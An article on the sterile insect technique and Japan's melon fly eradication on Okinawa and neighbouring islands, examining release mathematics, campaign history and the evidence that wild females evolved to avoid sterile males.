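# Evolved avoidance of sterile males in melon fly release programmes

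## How sterile-male releases work and why evasion seemed unlikely

The melon fly (*Zeugodacus cucurbitae*, which older papers list under *Dacus* or *Bactrocera*) is a fruit fly whose larvae feed inside melons, cucumbers, squash and many other crops. Between 1972 and 1993 Japan eradicated it from its southwestern islands by releasing billions of factory-bred flies sterilised by radiation. *Eradication of the Melon Fly, Bactrocera cucurbitae Coquillett, by Mass Release*, the project office's account by Kakinohana, Kuba and colleagues, dates the start to a trial on Kume Island. The method is called the sterile insect technique. Released males mate with wild females, the eggs from those matings do not hatch, and the wild population shrinks.

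During the Japanese campaign, researchers reported that wild females on Okinawa had begun to refuse sterile males. Insects tend to become resistant to insecticides eventually, but resistance to sterile males had seemed unlikely. The population still died out, and it is hard to say whether those females had really evolved or how close they came to defeating the programme. The case is also relevant to AI training, where researchers have argued that some methods of correcting a model are hard for it to evade.

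### From the factory to the unhatched egg

The idea came from Edward F. Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) who worked on the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. A family memoir, USDA's *The Life and Vision of Edward F. Knipling*, traces it to his observation in the 1930s that female screwworms mated only once, while males mated repeatedly. The flies were also sparse, with perhaps 25 to 50 per square mile in winter, when the population retreated to the far south of the country. Colleagues had meanwhile learned to rear large numbers of screwworms in the laboratory. Knipling reasoned that if defective males outnumbered wild ones ten to one and mated just as well, about 90% of wild females would mate with a defective male, leaving a smaller population for a second release.

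Knipling had no way to sterilise the males, so his idea lay mostly dormant until 1950, when a colleague read that the geneticist Hermann Muller had sterilised laboratory fruit flies with X-rays without spoiling their mating behaviour. Knipling (1955) then presented the principle to other entomologists in *Possibilities of Insect Control or Eradication*, and over about four decades release programmes cleared the screwworm from the southern United States, Mexico and Central America.

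Programmes today follow much the same steps: colonisation, mass rearing, sterilisation and systematic release (Bourtzis, Schetelig and colleagues, 2026, *The evolution of the sterile insect technique from concept to global application*). A factory keeps a large breeding colony, the mass-reared strain, and takes part of each generation for release. Technicians irradiate these insects, usually as pupae. The radiation damages the chromosomes in the sperm, causing dominant lethal mutations, which kill the embryo whatever genes the egg contributes. Aircraft or ground crews spread the insects over the whole area that the pest occupies. When a released male mates with a wild female, his sperm fertilise her eggs normally. Cell division then breaks down and the embryo dies, as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) describes for the screwworm.

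"Sterile" is therefore a slightly misleading word. Robinson, Knols and colleagues (2009), in *Conceptual framework and rationale*, a paper on using the technique against mosquitoes, point out that the male must deliver live sperm and enough seminal fluid of the right quality to make the female behave like any other mated female. A male with no sperm would be useless, as would one too weakened by radiation to get near a female. A heavier dose makes it more certain that every sperm carries a lethal mutation, but it also weakens the male, and Robinson and colleagues advise against accepting a weaker male to achieve complete sterility.

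### Why the decline accelerates

Suppose that wild females take sterile and wild males as they come. With M wild males and S sterile males in the field, the chance that a given mating is fertile is

P = M / (M + S).

The release ratio, S/M, is the number of sterile males per wild male. Let b be the number of daughters per female that would survive to breed if every mating were fertile, and let P = M/(S + M) be the fraction of matings that are fertile. The population multiplies by bP each generation, so it shrinks when bP is below 1, which means S must be larger than (b − 1) × M. If a pest can grow fivefold per generation, shrinking its population takes more than four sterile males per wild male.

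*Historical applications of induced sterilisation in field populations of mosquitoes* (Dame, Curtis and colleagues, 2009) reprints an example of Knipling's with that growth rate. In it, the programme releases nine million sterile males every generation against a population that starts with one million wild males. The figures below come from the exact formula. The reprinted table has 9,535 in the fourth generation because it rounds the release ratio.

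| Generation | Wild males | Release ratio | Chance of a fertile mating | Population multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9:1 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 18:1 | 5.3% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 131,579 | 68:1 | 1.4% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 9,480 | 949:1 | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| 5 | 50 | about 180,000:1 | 0.0006% | 0.00003 |

The first round of releases halves the population and the fourth removes more than 99% of what is left, because the programme still releases nine million sterile males after the wild males have become rare. Releasing the same number every generation is called constant release. If the managers had instead cut the releases to keep the ratio at 9:1, the population would only have halved each time, and 62,500 wild males would remain in the fifth generation instead of 50. Alphey (2023) concludes in *Sex or poison?* that sterile males are particularly good at removing the last few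 insects, which conventional methods often struggle to reach.

The same feedback can work against the programme. With three million sterile males instead of nine million, a quarter of matings are fertile and the population grows by 25%. The ratio of sterile to wild males then falls, so the population grows faster in each generation until crowding stops it. Managers therefore usually reduce the pest population by other means first, or begin releases in a season when it is already low.

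Everything so far assumes that a sterile male is as good as a wild male at winning matings. Competitiveness measures this, and is 1 when the two do equally well and 0.5 when two sterile males win as many matings as one wild male. Models such as the one in *Fruit fly control with the Sterile Insect Technique* weight the number of sterile males by their competitiveness, c, so that P = M / (M + cS). In Knipling's example, a competitiveness of 0.5 means that the population falls by 9% in the first generation instead of 50%, and takes until the eighth generation to drop to about a hundred males. Below about 0.44, it never falls. A preference among wild females for wild males has the same effect in the formula as poor performance by the sterile males, which is part of why the two are so hard to tell apart in the field.

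Competitiveness is also hard to measure. Dame and colleagues cite a house mosquito whose sterile males scored 0.75 in a cage but between 0.25 and 0.33 after release. Robinson and colleagues consider laboratory measurements inadequate at best and misleading at worst. Their warning is relevant to the melon fly because much of what is known about its mating comes from cages.

Real populations depart from the formula in other ways. If larvae are so crowded that half of them die anyway, halving the number of eggs that hatch may leave the number of adults unchanged. Sterile males also have little or no effect on females that mated elsewhere before flying in, so an isolated island is a much easier target than a stretch of mainland. Partly for these reasons, programmes aim for ratios far above the textbook ones. FAO guidance recommends starting with at least 100 to 150 sterile males per wild male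 to eradicate the Mediterranean fruit fly.

### How melon flies mate

To mate, a sterile male melon fly must be chosen by a female. Melon flies mate in leks, gatherings of males that females visit to choose a mate. The males at a lek control no food or egg-laying sites and don't help with the young. The review *Tephritid Fruit Fly Semiochemicals* describes fruit flies in general this way, with males providing only sperm and females choosing freely among them.

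Kuba and Koyama (1985), in *Mating Behavior of Wild Melon Flies, Dacus cucurbitae Coquillett*, watched the mating sequence on a tree inside a field cage. As dusk approached, males settled on the undersides of leaves, one to a leaf, and drove off any other male that approached. Each then vibrated his wings and released a sex pheromone. A female approached a chosen male from the front, and he attempted to mate. Shelly and Villalobos (1995), summarising earlier work in *Cue Lure and the Mating Behavior of Male Melon Flies*, report that the wing-fanning makes a high-pitched buzz and also helps to spread the pheromone. Sound, scent and sight are thus all available to a female, and she may use more than one of them.

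Wild flies in the open behave much the same way. Iwahashi and Majima (1986), in *Lek Formation and Male-Male Competition in the Melon Fly, Dacus cucurbitae Coquillett*, found that males gathered in the late afternoon on weeds at the edges of melon and cucumber fields and defended their places by wing vibration, fighting or mounting. Only about one in 61 encounters with females led to mating, which Iwahashi and Majima interpreted as female choice. Some of those females may not have been ready to mate, so the ratio alone does not establish choice, but a later field study, *Lekking Behaviour and Male-Male Rivalry in the Melon Fly Bactrocera cucurbitae* (2016), also found that females were highly selective.

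Female melon flies, unlike Knipling's screwworms, may mate more than once. How soon a female remates depends partly on her first mate. *Methoprene application and diet protein supplementation to male melon fly* reports that giving males a hormone-like compound and extra protein alters the later remating of their mates. Sterile males tend to be less effective than wild males at deterring females from remating. The technique can still work if the sterile males' sperm compete well with wild males' sperm, and Dame and colleagues call it a misunderstanding that the target species must be monogamous. However, a female who has mated with a sterile male can sometimes recover part of her lost fertility by mating again.

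### Why immunity looked impossible

An insecticide typically acts on one or a few points in an insect's chemistry, and a mutation that alters such a point, or helps the insect break the poison down, can spread quickly. Radiation, by contrast, breaks the chromosomes in different places in different sperm, and most irradiated sperm carry several lethal mutations, so no single change in the egg could repair them all. Robinson and colleagues describe an almost infinite variety of these mutations and find it "inconceivable" that wild females could become resistant to their effects.

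Other ways of making males sterile lack this protection. Males can be genetically engineered so that one inserted gene, identical in every released male, kills their offspring. Robinson and colleagues expect that a natural variant able to weaken that gene's effect would spread very fast. Some programmes use males carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them sterile with females who lack it. According to *Wolbachia pipientis Associated With Tephritid Fruit Fly Pests*, the wild population could in principle pick up a bacterial strain that lets the eggs survive, though this seems unlikely during a programme.

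A second reason for confidence was that the released males belong to the pest's own species. A wild female's usual way of recognising a mate should lead her to accept them, and a female choosy enough to reject them might also reject wild males. Bull and Gomulkiewicz (2022), in *The sterile insect technique is protected from evolution of mate discrimination*, consider this as one explanation for why such resistance has rarely been reported. They do not rely on it, because males bred for generations in a factory may come to court differently. The scarcity of reports is also weaker evidence than it appears because, as they concede, choosy females are hard to detect in a programme that is failing for other reasons too. Successful programmes are stronger evidence, since any resistance that evolved in those populations did not evolve fast enough to save them.

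The argument from lethal mutations is sound, but it covers only what happens after mating. A female that avoids mating with sterile males does not need resistance to their sperm. *Targeting male mosquito mating behaviour for malaria control* (Diabate and Tripet, 2015) quotes Huettel's description of the technique as "an exercise in post-mating reproductive isolation". The phrase comes from the study of how species form. When two groups can mate but produce no offspring together, selection favours individuals that mate within their own group, and a barrier to mating between the groups may evolve. A release programme deliberately creates the initial condition, matings that produce no offspring, on an enormous scale.

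It also undoes some of the protection the mutations provide. The lethal mutations differ from sperm to sperm, but the males carrying them come from one colony and share the same ancestry and rearing conditions. Diabate and Tripet suggest that mass-reared males may have a narrower range of mating traits than wild males, and that repeated releases could lead wild females to evolve a preference for traits found only in wild males.

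### What mating avoidance needs in order to evolve

Mating avoidance means that a wild female is less willing to mate with a sterile male than with a wild one. Behavioural resistance is an inherited form of this avoidance that spreads through a wild population because of the releases. Robinson and colleagues set out three requirements: mating with a sterile male must disadvantage the female, she must be able to recognise sterile males by some trait, and her response to that trait must be heritable.

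A female always loses offspring by mating with a sterile male. Robinson and colleagues put the loss at 100%, since none of the eggs that a fully sterile male fertilises will hatch. This slightly overstates the lifetime loss in a species that remates, but the selection pressure is still severe. At a release ratio of nine sterile males to one wild male, a female twice as ready to accept a wild male as a sterile one would leave about 1.8 times as many offspring as a female with no preference.

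A female's ability to recognise a sterile male depends on the species and how it mates. Robinson and colleagues contrast lekking species with the *Anopheles* mosquitoes that carry malaria, whose females fly towards a swarm and are seized without courtship by males leaving it. Resistance seems less likely where females have so little choice of mate. The contrast may be less sharp, however, since Diabate and Tripet mention early video tracking in which female mosquitoes approached several males before pairing with one. Either way, the melon fly is among the species most open to avoidance, because its males display at length and its females are selective.

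Mass-reared melon flies differ from wild ones in ways a female might notice. *Mating Behavior of Wild and Mass-Reared Strains of the Melon Fly* (Koyama, Nakamori and Kuba, 1986) reports that the mass-reared strain started mating earlier in the evening, when the light was stronger. *Mating time and call frequency of males between mass-reared and wild strains* (Matsuyama and Kuba, 2009) reports that mass-reared males from Okinawa, after about 150 generations in captivity, called less often than wild males. The wild males came from Taiwan, so some of the difference could be geographical.

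Differences between sterile and wild males do not necessarily make sterile males less successful at mating. In Koyama and colleagues' field cage, the two strains mated at random. When Shelly and Villalobos put three sterile males, three wild males and three wild females together in small cages in Hawaii, the sterile males obtained 75 of the 87 matings, although females could not leave these 30-centimetre cubes as they could a lek. Avoidance benefits females only if they can use a difference to recognise sterile males and reject them.

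Theory is least informative about the requirement of heritability, and Robinson and colleagues do not say how often it holds. Wild females must already differ in how they respond to sterile males, or a mutation must make them differ, and daughters must resemble their mothers in this response. Bull and Gomulkiewicz suggest that a likely source of such variation is preferences that evolved earlier, for instance to keep females from mating with the wrong species or strain. Diabate and Tripet think avoidance is more likely in long programmes that seldom renew the factory strain, and against wild populations with a good deal of unmapped genetic variation. To test for heritable avoidance in a particular population, researchers need to compare females whose ancestors lived through the releases with females whose ancestors never met a sterile male, rearing both groups alike so that age and upbringing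 cannot account for the difference.

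## The Okinawa melon fly campaign, 1972–1993

The melon fly entered Japan from the south, appearing in 1919 in the Yaeyama Islands, the group closest to Taiwan. By 1929 it had reached the Miyako Islands, where it stopped for about forty years. Kohatsu and Kinjo (1993), in *Process of Eradication of the Melon Fly from Yaeyama Island*, date its arrival on Kume Island to 1970 and on Okinawa Island to 1972. By 1974 it occupied all of the Amami Islands, which lie between Okinawa and the Japanese mainland.

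To protect the mainland, the law barred growers on infested islands from shipping out melons, tomatoes, mangoes and other host crops, though it allowed some out after fumigation. The United States returned Okinawa to Japan in 1972. That year, the agriculture ministry began the eradication trial on Kume as part of its plans to develop the islands. Okinawa Prefecture then cleared its remaining island groups one after another. The table combines figures from Kakinohana and colleagues with those of Yoshizawa, a plant quarantine official who reviewed the programme in 1997. The release figures include all sterile flies, while the population estimates for Kume and Miyako include only males.

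| Islands | Area | Wild population at its seasonal peak | Sterile flies per week | Total released | Officially free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kume | 60 km² | 2.5 million males | 1–4 million | 0.36 billion | September 1978 |
| Miyako | 227 km² | 34.4 million males | 30–48 million | 6.34 billion | November 1987 |
| Okinawa | 1,379 km² | 110 million flies | 80–185 million | 30.94 billion | Late 1990 |
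| Yaeyama | 586 km² | – | 44–90 million | 15.44 billion | October 1993 |

### The trial on Kume

Researchers estimated Kume's wild population by releasing marked flies and checking what share of the flies they later caught were marked. The factory, on Ishigaki Island, could at first produce only 1 to 1.5 million flies a week, too few for a population of that size. From December 1972 to December 1974, workers therefore reduced the wild population by putting out fibre blocks and cotton ropes soaked in insecticide and cue-lure, a scent that attracts male melon flies, and by spraying a poisoned protein bait.

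Releases began in February 1975. Workers left the sterile flies as pupae in about 200 containers around the island, and the adults emerged on their own. Managers judged progress by the trap ratio, the number of sterile males caught in monitoring traps for each wild male.

| From | Sterile flies per week | Trap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| February 1975 | about 1 million | never above 1 |
| September 1975 | 2 million | 10 by May 1976 |
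| May 1976 | 3.5–4 million | above 100 |

The trap ratio rose at least a hundredfold when the number of sterile flies released increased fourfold. If the wild population had stayed the same, the ratio would have risen only about fourfold. The season and the survival of the released flies also affect the ratio, but most of the increase probably came from the collapse of the wild population. This feedback makes constant release so effective once it passes the threshold. A model of the eradication had indicated that Kume needed about 4 million flies a week.

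Kakinohana and colleagues report that infested fruit disappeared in August 1976. *The Eradication Project of the Melon Fly in Okinawa Prefecture, Japan* (Kakinohana 1993) dates both the increase to 4 million flies and the last infested fruit a few months later than they do. After another year (about eight generations) without infested fruit, the project concluded that the fly was gone, and in September 1978 the government allowed Kume's growers to ship their produce freely.

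Melon flies had come back to Kume four times by 1982, although the project was still releasing about 6 million sterile pupae a month there. In *Invasion of Kume Is. by the Melon Fly, Dacus cucurbitae COQUILLETT*, Koyama and Tanaka (1984) traced the flies to nearby islets where the wild population was high in summer, and thought the invaders had been able to breed because the released pupae were in poor condition. Each time, the project released about 20 million more pupae a month, which removed the flies by the following spring.

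### Weak flies and hot spots on Miyako

Okinawa Island and its neighbours would need at least 100 million sterile flies a week, about 25 times as many as Kume had needed, and nobody in the programme had worked on that scale. The planners chose to practise on the smaller Miyako group while they enlarged a new factory in Naha. They left the Yaeyama group until last because it was the most exposed to new flies from Taiwan.

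Suppression on Miyako began in December 1983. Each month, helicopters dropped 40 short pieces of cotton string per hectare, soaked in cue-lure and insecticide. This cut the number of wild males to less than 5% of its level in the same season before the campaign. In August 1984 the project started releasing 30 million sterile flies a week. Crews on the main islands chilled newly emerged adults to 2–5°C to immobilise them, then dropped them from the air instead of leaving pupae in containers.

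This should have been plenty, since a twentieth of Miyako's peak population is fewer than 2 million males. Yet the results were still disappointing a year later. In the early stage, every trap ratio was below 10 and some were below 1. Kakinohana and colleagues blame weak flight, which they think was caused by machines that sifted the pupae from their bedding three days after pupation. Kakinohana added in 1993 that only 70-odd per cent of the pupae produced adults and that only 40–60% survived until release. The staff delayed sifting until the fifth or sixth day and redesigned the boxes in which the adults emerged so that the young flies could spread their wings and feed more easily.

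The improved flies raised the trap ratios to between 10 and 100 in most places, but wild flies continued to breed in some districts, which the programme called hot spots. The first was Shimoji, a vegetable-growing area, where the project released an extra 6 million flies a week from October 1985. It added another 6 million from February 1986 around Ueno and part of Hirara, where new hot spots had appeared, and began a third round over a wider area in May.

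Until April 1986, between 0.1% and 10% of the host fruit surveyed on Miyako was infested. Infestation then fell rapidly, reaching zero in November, and the traps caught no wild flies from February 1987. By the end, all the trap ratios exceeded 100.

### From south to north on Okinawa

The campaign in the Okinawa group began in May 1986, while Miyako still needed sterile flies. The factory could not yet supply both, so the managers started with the central and southern parts of Okinawa Island, where wild flies were most abundant, and worked north as production grew. Poisoned lure again cut the number of wild males in the first area to about a twentieth of its previous level. In November 1986 the project began releasing 87 million sterile flies a week in that area and moved the suppression work north, leaving out the mountains, where there were few flies.

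The managers began releasing a further 20 million flies a week in March 1987. They increased this to 40 million in January 1988 and extended the releases to all of northern Okinawa that April. Across the island group, releases peaked at 185 million flies a week. The traps and fruit surveys found no wild flies or infested fruit from December 1989 onwards.

As on Miyako, releases were uniform at first, and hot spots then emerged. Nakamori, Shiga and Kinjo (1993), in *Characteristics of Hot Spots of Melon Fly, Bactrocera (Dacus) cucurbitae COQUILLETT*, define a hot spot as an area where the ratio of sterile to wild flies hardly increases despite frequent and intensive releases. They divided southern Okinawa into four zones according to when flies and host fruit were abundant, and found the hot spots in the zone that had fruit all year. Traps there caught more than one fly a day on average throughout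 the year. In the other zones, either fruit was always scarce or the supply fell for part of the year, and fly numbers fell with it.

A uniform release works badly in such places. Every hectare receives the same number of sterile males, so a district with ten times the usual density of wild males has only a tenth of the usual release ratio. Flies with a constant supply of fruit also breed faster, so it takes a higher ratio to stop the population from growing.

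The managers therefore sent extra sterile flies to the hot spots. In the southern bitter-gourd fields, they began releasing them from the ground five months after the main releases started, and from aircraft in March 1988. Aircraft could not release flies over an oil storage base in central Okinawa, so wild flies bred there and spread into the surrounding area until ground crews released sterile flies around the base.

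### Whether the extra flies were a response to resistance

David, Kaser and colleagues (2013) give another reason for the changes in release numbers. In *Release of genetically engineered insects*, they write that wild females in the Japanese programme evolved to reject sterile males, and that the programme succeeded by "altering release numbers to counter evolved behavioral resistance". They cite a 2004 review by scientists from the programme for the evolved rejection, but give no separate source for the claim that release numbers were changed to counter it.

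The programme's own accounts do not support that motive. Kakinohana and colleagues attribute the extra releases on Okinawa to hot spots and never mention unreceptive females. They discuss weak flight, but as a problem on Miyako. Kakinohana, writing alone in 1993, attributes the releases to the year-round trouble spots of the south and the oil base. He adds that population estimates had led staff to expect hot spots in the south before the campaign began, and so before females there could have evolved in response to it.

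Japanese officials were also willing to record suspected resistance as a reason for changing their methods. In the Bonin Islands, surveys suggested that some oriental fruit flies, a related pest, responded poorly to the lure used to kill males. Yoshizawa reports that the programme there adopted sterile releases for that reason, but gives no comparable reason for the numbers of melon flies released on Okinawa.

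This evidence concerns the managers' intentions and does not establish whether Okinawa's females were avoiding sterile males. Iwahashi, who was part of the programme, warned in a discussion of its problems that continuous releases would select for highly discriminating females. Avoidance could also have contributed to the hot spots, because wild flies persist and the trap ratio stays low wherever females refuse sterile males. Cue-lure traps count males but cannot show which ones the females accept. Nakamori and colleagues linked the hot spots to year-round fruit, which makes an ecological explanation more likely but does not rule out some avoidance.

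Extra sterile males would have helped in either case, so the programme may have overcome some resistance without setting out to do so.

### Yaeyama and the end of the campaign

Suppression in Yaeyama began in October 1989. On Ishigaki, the most populous island of the group, it reduced trap catches of wild flies to about a tenth of the previous year's level. The project released 44 million sterile flies a week over Ishigaki and neighbouring Taketomi from January 1990. It added 43 million a week over the remaining islands from November, and released another 3 million from April 1991. On several small islands, wild flies disappeared from the traps as soon as the releases started.

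It is less clear when the last wild fly died. Kakinohana and colleagues say the traps caught none in Yaeyama after September 1991. Kohatsu and Kinjo report two later males, one on Yonaguni in June 1992 and one on Iriomote in June 1993. They think the first may have been a stray from outside the islands, and conclude that the second probably was. Iriomote is about 200 kilometres from Taiwan, Taiwanese fishing boats sometimes anchored in the bay near the trap, and the traps in that area had caught no other wild fly for two and a half years.

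The second male turned up during the government's final inspection, which ran from May to August 1993. Inspectors found no melon fly larvae in the 187,604 fruits they collected. Their traps caught 252,687 sterile flies and the one wild male. Staff identified released flies by their fluorescent dye, which showed under ultraviolet light, and dissected any doubtful males to examine their testes. The ministry held a public hearing and removed Yaeyama from the list of infested areas at the end of October, 74 years after the fly's discovery there.

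The work in Okinawa Prefecture cost 17 billion yen, excluding staff pay, and used about 53 billion sterile flies. A separate campaign cleared the Amami Islands by 1989 with flies from its own factory. Yoshizawa gives national totals of 20.4 billion yen and 62.5 billion flies, or about a third of a yen per fly.

### Releases since 1993

The prefecture kept releasing sterile flies after it had eradicated the wild ones. Melon flies were still common in Taiwan, and travellers could bring them in with infested fruit. In 1993 Kakinohana argued for continued releases in Yaeyama and in places with heavy traffic, partly because the releases would keep residents aware of the danger. By 1997 the prefecture was releasing 70 million flies a week all year round.

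These preventive releases were still under way in April 2025. The prefecture's pest control centre explained in *Preventing the Spread of Bactrocera tau* (2025), a notice to local agencies, that any melon flies seen in Okinawa were sterile ones released to prevent a new invasion. The notice was about *Zeugodacus tau* (also called *Bactrocera tau*), a relative of the melon fly that attacks many of the same crops.

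A trap in Nago, in northern Okinawa, caught *Z. tau* in March 2024, the first record of the species from Okinawa Island. Traps on Ishigaki had caught it in 1998 and 2003. Inspectors found infested fruit in May 2024. The city of Uruma (2024) told gardeners in a leaflet that crews were releasing sterile melon flies in the affected area too, in case melon flies had arrived with *Z. tau*.

Releasing sterile melon flies does not control *Z. tau*, so the prefecture began rearing and sterilising that species and started trial releases in June 2025. Emergency restrictions on moving host fruit began in April 2025 and will last until 31 March 2027, according to the pest control centre's *Bactrocera tau* handbook (2026). Boards soaked in lure and insecticide have had uncertain results. According to the agriculture ministry's summary of its third meeting on the fly (2025), traps in the Amami Islands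 had caught sterile *Z. tau* released in Okinawa, which suggests that wild ones can make the same crossing.

The new fly has continued to spread. By 21 August 2026, Okinawa Prefecture (2026) had recorded infested fruit in 34 municipalities, which cover all of Okinawa Island and several smaller islands, including Kume. It had recorded none in Miyakojima. The ministry (2025) has budgeted 450 million yen for facilities to rear sterile insects for use against *Z. tau* and other pests.

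## The mating tests that suggested evolved avoidance

The claim that Okinawa's melon flies evolved to refuse sterile males goes back to two short papers in *Applied Entomology and Zoology*. Hibino and Iwahashi (1989), in *Mating Receptivity of Wild Type Females for Wild Type Males*, compared how receptive wild females were to wild males and to males of the mass-reared strain. In 1991 they reported that wild females unreceptive to sterilised males had appeared on Okinawa during the eradication programme.

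Kasuya (1995), in *Incipient Post-Copulatory Isolation and Morphological Divergence in the Melon Fly, Bactrocera cucurbitae*, followed up the 1991 result and summarised it without giving mating rates. By that account, females from Okinawa Island and females from Ishigaki, in the Yaeyama group, preferred different males. Sterile males were being released on Okinawa at the time, but not on Ishigaki. Hibino and Iwahashi proposed that the releases had caused the difference, since females on Okinawa who avoided sterile males would have left more offspring.

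### How females could tell the males apart

Iwahashi, of the University of the Ryukyus, had been studying since 1986 how mass rearing changed the flies' mating. Iwahashi's *Influence of the mass rearing on the mating behavior of the melon fly* reports that mass-reared males competed poorly against wild males in the lek. Females that had mated with mass-reared males also remated more often, and sooner, than females that had mated with wild males.

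The project also distinguished two ways males approached females. Some vibrated their wings at a female for a while before trying to mount her, while others tried to mount as soon as they met her. Mass-reared males succeeded with wild females only when they skipped the wing vibration. Iwahashi took this to mean that wild females used the vibration to discriminate against mass-reared males.

Iwahashi's next project, in 1991, helps to explain why skipping courtship might work. On video, a female refusing a male raised her wings and turned them forward, rubbed her wings or body with her legs, pushed out her ovipositor or turned away, and the male kept vibrating. To accept, she faced him with her wings folded, her middle legs stretched out sideways and her forelegs together, and he then tried to mount. Courtship therefore gives a female time to assess and refuse a male, and a male who mounts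 at once leaves her little of that time.

*野菜の害虫 IV 双翅目 ウリミバエ* (2001), a review of melon fly research by Japan's Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries Research Council Secretariat, states the finding less absolutely, reporting that females refused courting mass-reared males more often than courting wild males. It also describes an analysis that could distinguish wild, mass-reared and irradiated males by their courtship sounds, although females may not be able to detect the differences that an analyst can find in recordings.

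Kuba and Koyama (1982) observed that males' wing vibration and abdomen beating seemed to accompany pheromone release, so a male that vibrates differently may also smell different or spread his scent less well. Iwahashi's observation narrows the cue to something that happens during courtship, but it doesn't show whether females were responding to sound, scent or movement.

Whatever the cue was, wild females need not have evolved to refuse these males. Females whose ancestors had never met a sterile male might have refused them too. Iwahashi attributed the males' poor performance to domestication and advised keeping release programmes as short as possible. The finding meets one of the three requirements for behavioural resistance, that females can recognise sterile males, but does not show whether the releases had made females on Okinawa better at recognising them or more inclined to refuse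 them.

It also suggests that further avoidance would have meant resisting males that mounted at once. If courting factory males were already failing, only those sudden matings still left females without offspring. Selection would then have favoured females that resisted them, even if they lost a few matings with wild males that behaved the same way. The Secretariat's review adds that females accept non-courting males more readily as they age, so any comparison of two groups of females has to match them for age.

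### Why Hibino and Iwahashi needed a second island

Field data alone cannot separate a poor male from a choosy female. Bull and Gomulkiewicz write a female's preference for wild males as π, which is 1 if she has no preference and 2 if she is twice as ready to accept a wild male as a sterile one. With competitiveness, c, added to their formula, the chance that a mating is fertile becomes

P = πM / (πM + cS) = M / (M + (c/π)S).

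Only the ratio c/π matters to the population, so halving the males' competitiveness has exactly the same effect as doubling the females' preference.

A comparison between islands avoids this problem. If females from Okinawa and Ishigaki are offered males from the same factory strain, c is the same for both groups, so a real difference in how often they accept those males must come from the females. Strain deterioration alone would make the males less attractive to females from both islands. This is the main strength of the 1991 comparison, and why its result deserves more weight than a general report that sterile males were mating poorly.

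Ishigaki was also a sensible control. Kasuya reasoned from the dates of the fly's northward spread that Okinawa's flies descended from Ishigaki's by way of Miyako, so the two populations shared ancestors as recently as 1929. At seven generations a year, they had been apart for at most 420 generations by Kasuya's 1989 study. Kasuya calls this a natural experiment, with Okinawa as the treated group.

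### How many generations of selection

Far fewer than 420 of those generations had lived through the releases. According to Kakinohana and colleagues, crews began releasing sterile flies in southern Okinawa in November 1986. The final report on Iwahashi's project, for the fiscal year that ended in March 1989, lists the paper on unreceptive females under an earlier title, which described them as resistant to sterile males. Hibino and Iwahashi had therefore probably finished their tests by early 1989, less than two and a half years after the releases started.

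At seven generations a year, that allows at most about 17 generations of selection, and fewer if they collected the females in 1988 or in a district where releases began later. Kakinohana, in *The Eradication Project of the Melon Fly in Okinawa Prefecture, Japan*, counts about eight generations a year on Kume, which would raise the maximum to 19 or 20. Some sterile flies had reached Okinawa from Kume before 1986, but the Kume programme was much smaller, and its strays can hardly have put much pressure on a population that peaked at around 110 million.

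Even 17 generations may be an overestimate. Counts of seven or eight a year probably reflect how fast a fly can develop from egg to adult. The generation time relevant to evolution is the average age of mothers when they lay, and melon flies can keep laying for a long time. The Secretariat's review gives a mean generation of 82.7 days at 27°C, which would allow only about 11 generations between November 1986 and March 1989. That figure seems to come from well-kept flies. Wild females presumably die younger, which would shorten the generation, but cool winters would lengthen it.

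Females lost so much by mating with sterile males that their behaviour could have evolved in 11 to 17 generations. But a change that fast needs variation that was already present and fairly strongly inherited. A new mutation would have had very little time to become common.

### Kasuya's crosses between the islands

Kasuya ran mating tests on the descendants of wild flies caught on Okinawa and Ishigaki in May 1989. The eradication project office collected the Okinawa flies in the island's central district. Kasuya bred both populations in the laboratory at 25°C, then put one unmated female and one unmated male in each small plastic cup. Females from each island were paired with males from each island, with 30 pairs for each of the four combinations. Kasuya checked the cups under red light nightly for 11 nights.

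The four groups mated equally often, but about 10% fewer eggs hatched when the parents came from different islands, whichever island the mother came from. In a second test, Kasuya pooled the mated females from each cross, collected more eggs and found the same pattern.

None of these males was sterile or factory-bred, so the crosses do not test avoidance directly. They do count against one mundane explanation for the 1991 result, that Okinawa's females were slow to mate with any male, because such females should have mated less often in the cups. However, each female had only one male and 11 nights to accept him, so a mild preference could easily have gone undetected.

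The lower hatch rate weakens the case that the releases caused the differences between the islands. Females on Okinawa benefited from avoiding sterile males, but not from having fewer eggs hatch after mating with wild males from Ishigaki, which they would never meet. The difference in hatch rate is more likely a by-product of the two populations drifting or adapting apart for other reasons, and their mate preferences could have diverged in the same way.

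Kasuya calculated from data on *Drosophila* fruit flies that a 10% loss of hatching would normally take about 50,000 years to evolve, but these populations had been apart for 60 years or less. Kasuya concluded that such barriers can evolve roughly a thousand times faster than the *Drosophila* data suggest. Alternatively, the populations may have been apart for longer. Their recent common ancestry is inferred from the dates on which people first noticed the flies, and the flies took 41 years to get from Miyako to Kume, across more than 200 kilometres of sea. If some of Okinawa's founders came from outside the Ryukyus, the hatching result would be less surprising and Ishigaki would be a poorer control.

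### Larger flies on Okinawa

Kasuya also measured the next laboratory generation, giving the larvae from both islands the same ration of pumpkin. Okinawa flies of both sexes had longer wings. Okinawa females were wider between the eyes, and Okinawa males had longer middle legs. Females were larger than males in both populations, and the difference was greater in the Okinawa flies in three of the four measurements. Because both populations grew up in the same conditions, these differences were probably inherited.

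Kasuya thought sterile males might be responsible. In unpublished laboratory work, Nakamori, a scientist in the programme, had found that large females managed to mate with the males they preferred, but small females did not. If that held in the field, selection for avoiding sterile males would also have favoured large females, because they could act on their preference.

Iwahashi's 1991 project complicates this link. In containers with one large and one small male from the mass-reared strain, small females mated significantly more often with the small male, while neither male had a clear advantage with large females. Nakamori's observation might lead one to expect the opposite. The two results need not conflict, because the females may have been choosing on different traits, and a small male may find it easier to mount a small female. But they do not support a general rule that only large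 females can choose.

Kasuya put the differences in size at less than three standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals within a population vary. Very weak selection could produce that over 420 generations, because it requires a change of less than 0.01 standard deviations per generation. If the releases were the cause, the whole change had to happen in about 17 generations. The response to selection each generation equals the trait's heritability multiplied by how far the breeding flies exceed the population average. With Kasuya's heritability of about 0.3 for body size, each standard deviation of difference between the islands would have required the breeding flies to be 0.2 standard deviations larger than average in every generation. With Iwahashi's estimate of 0.62, from comparing parents with offspring in the mass-reared strain, they would have had to be about 0.1 standard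 deviations larger.

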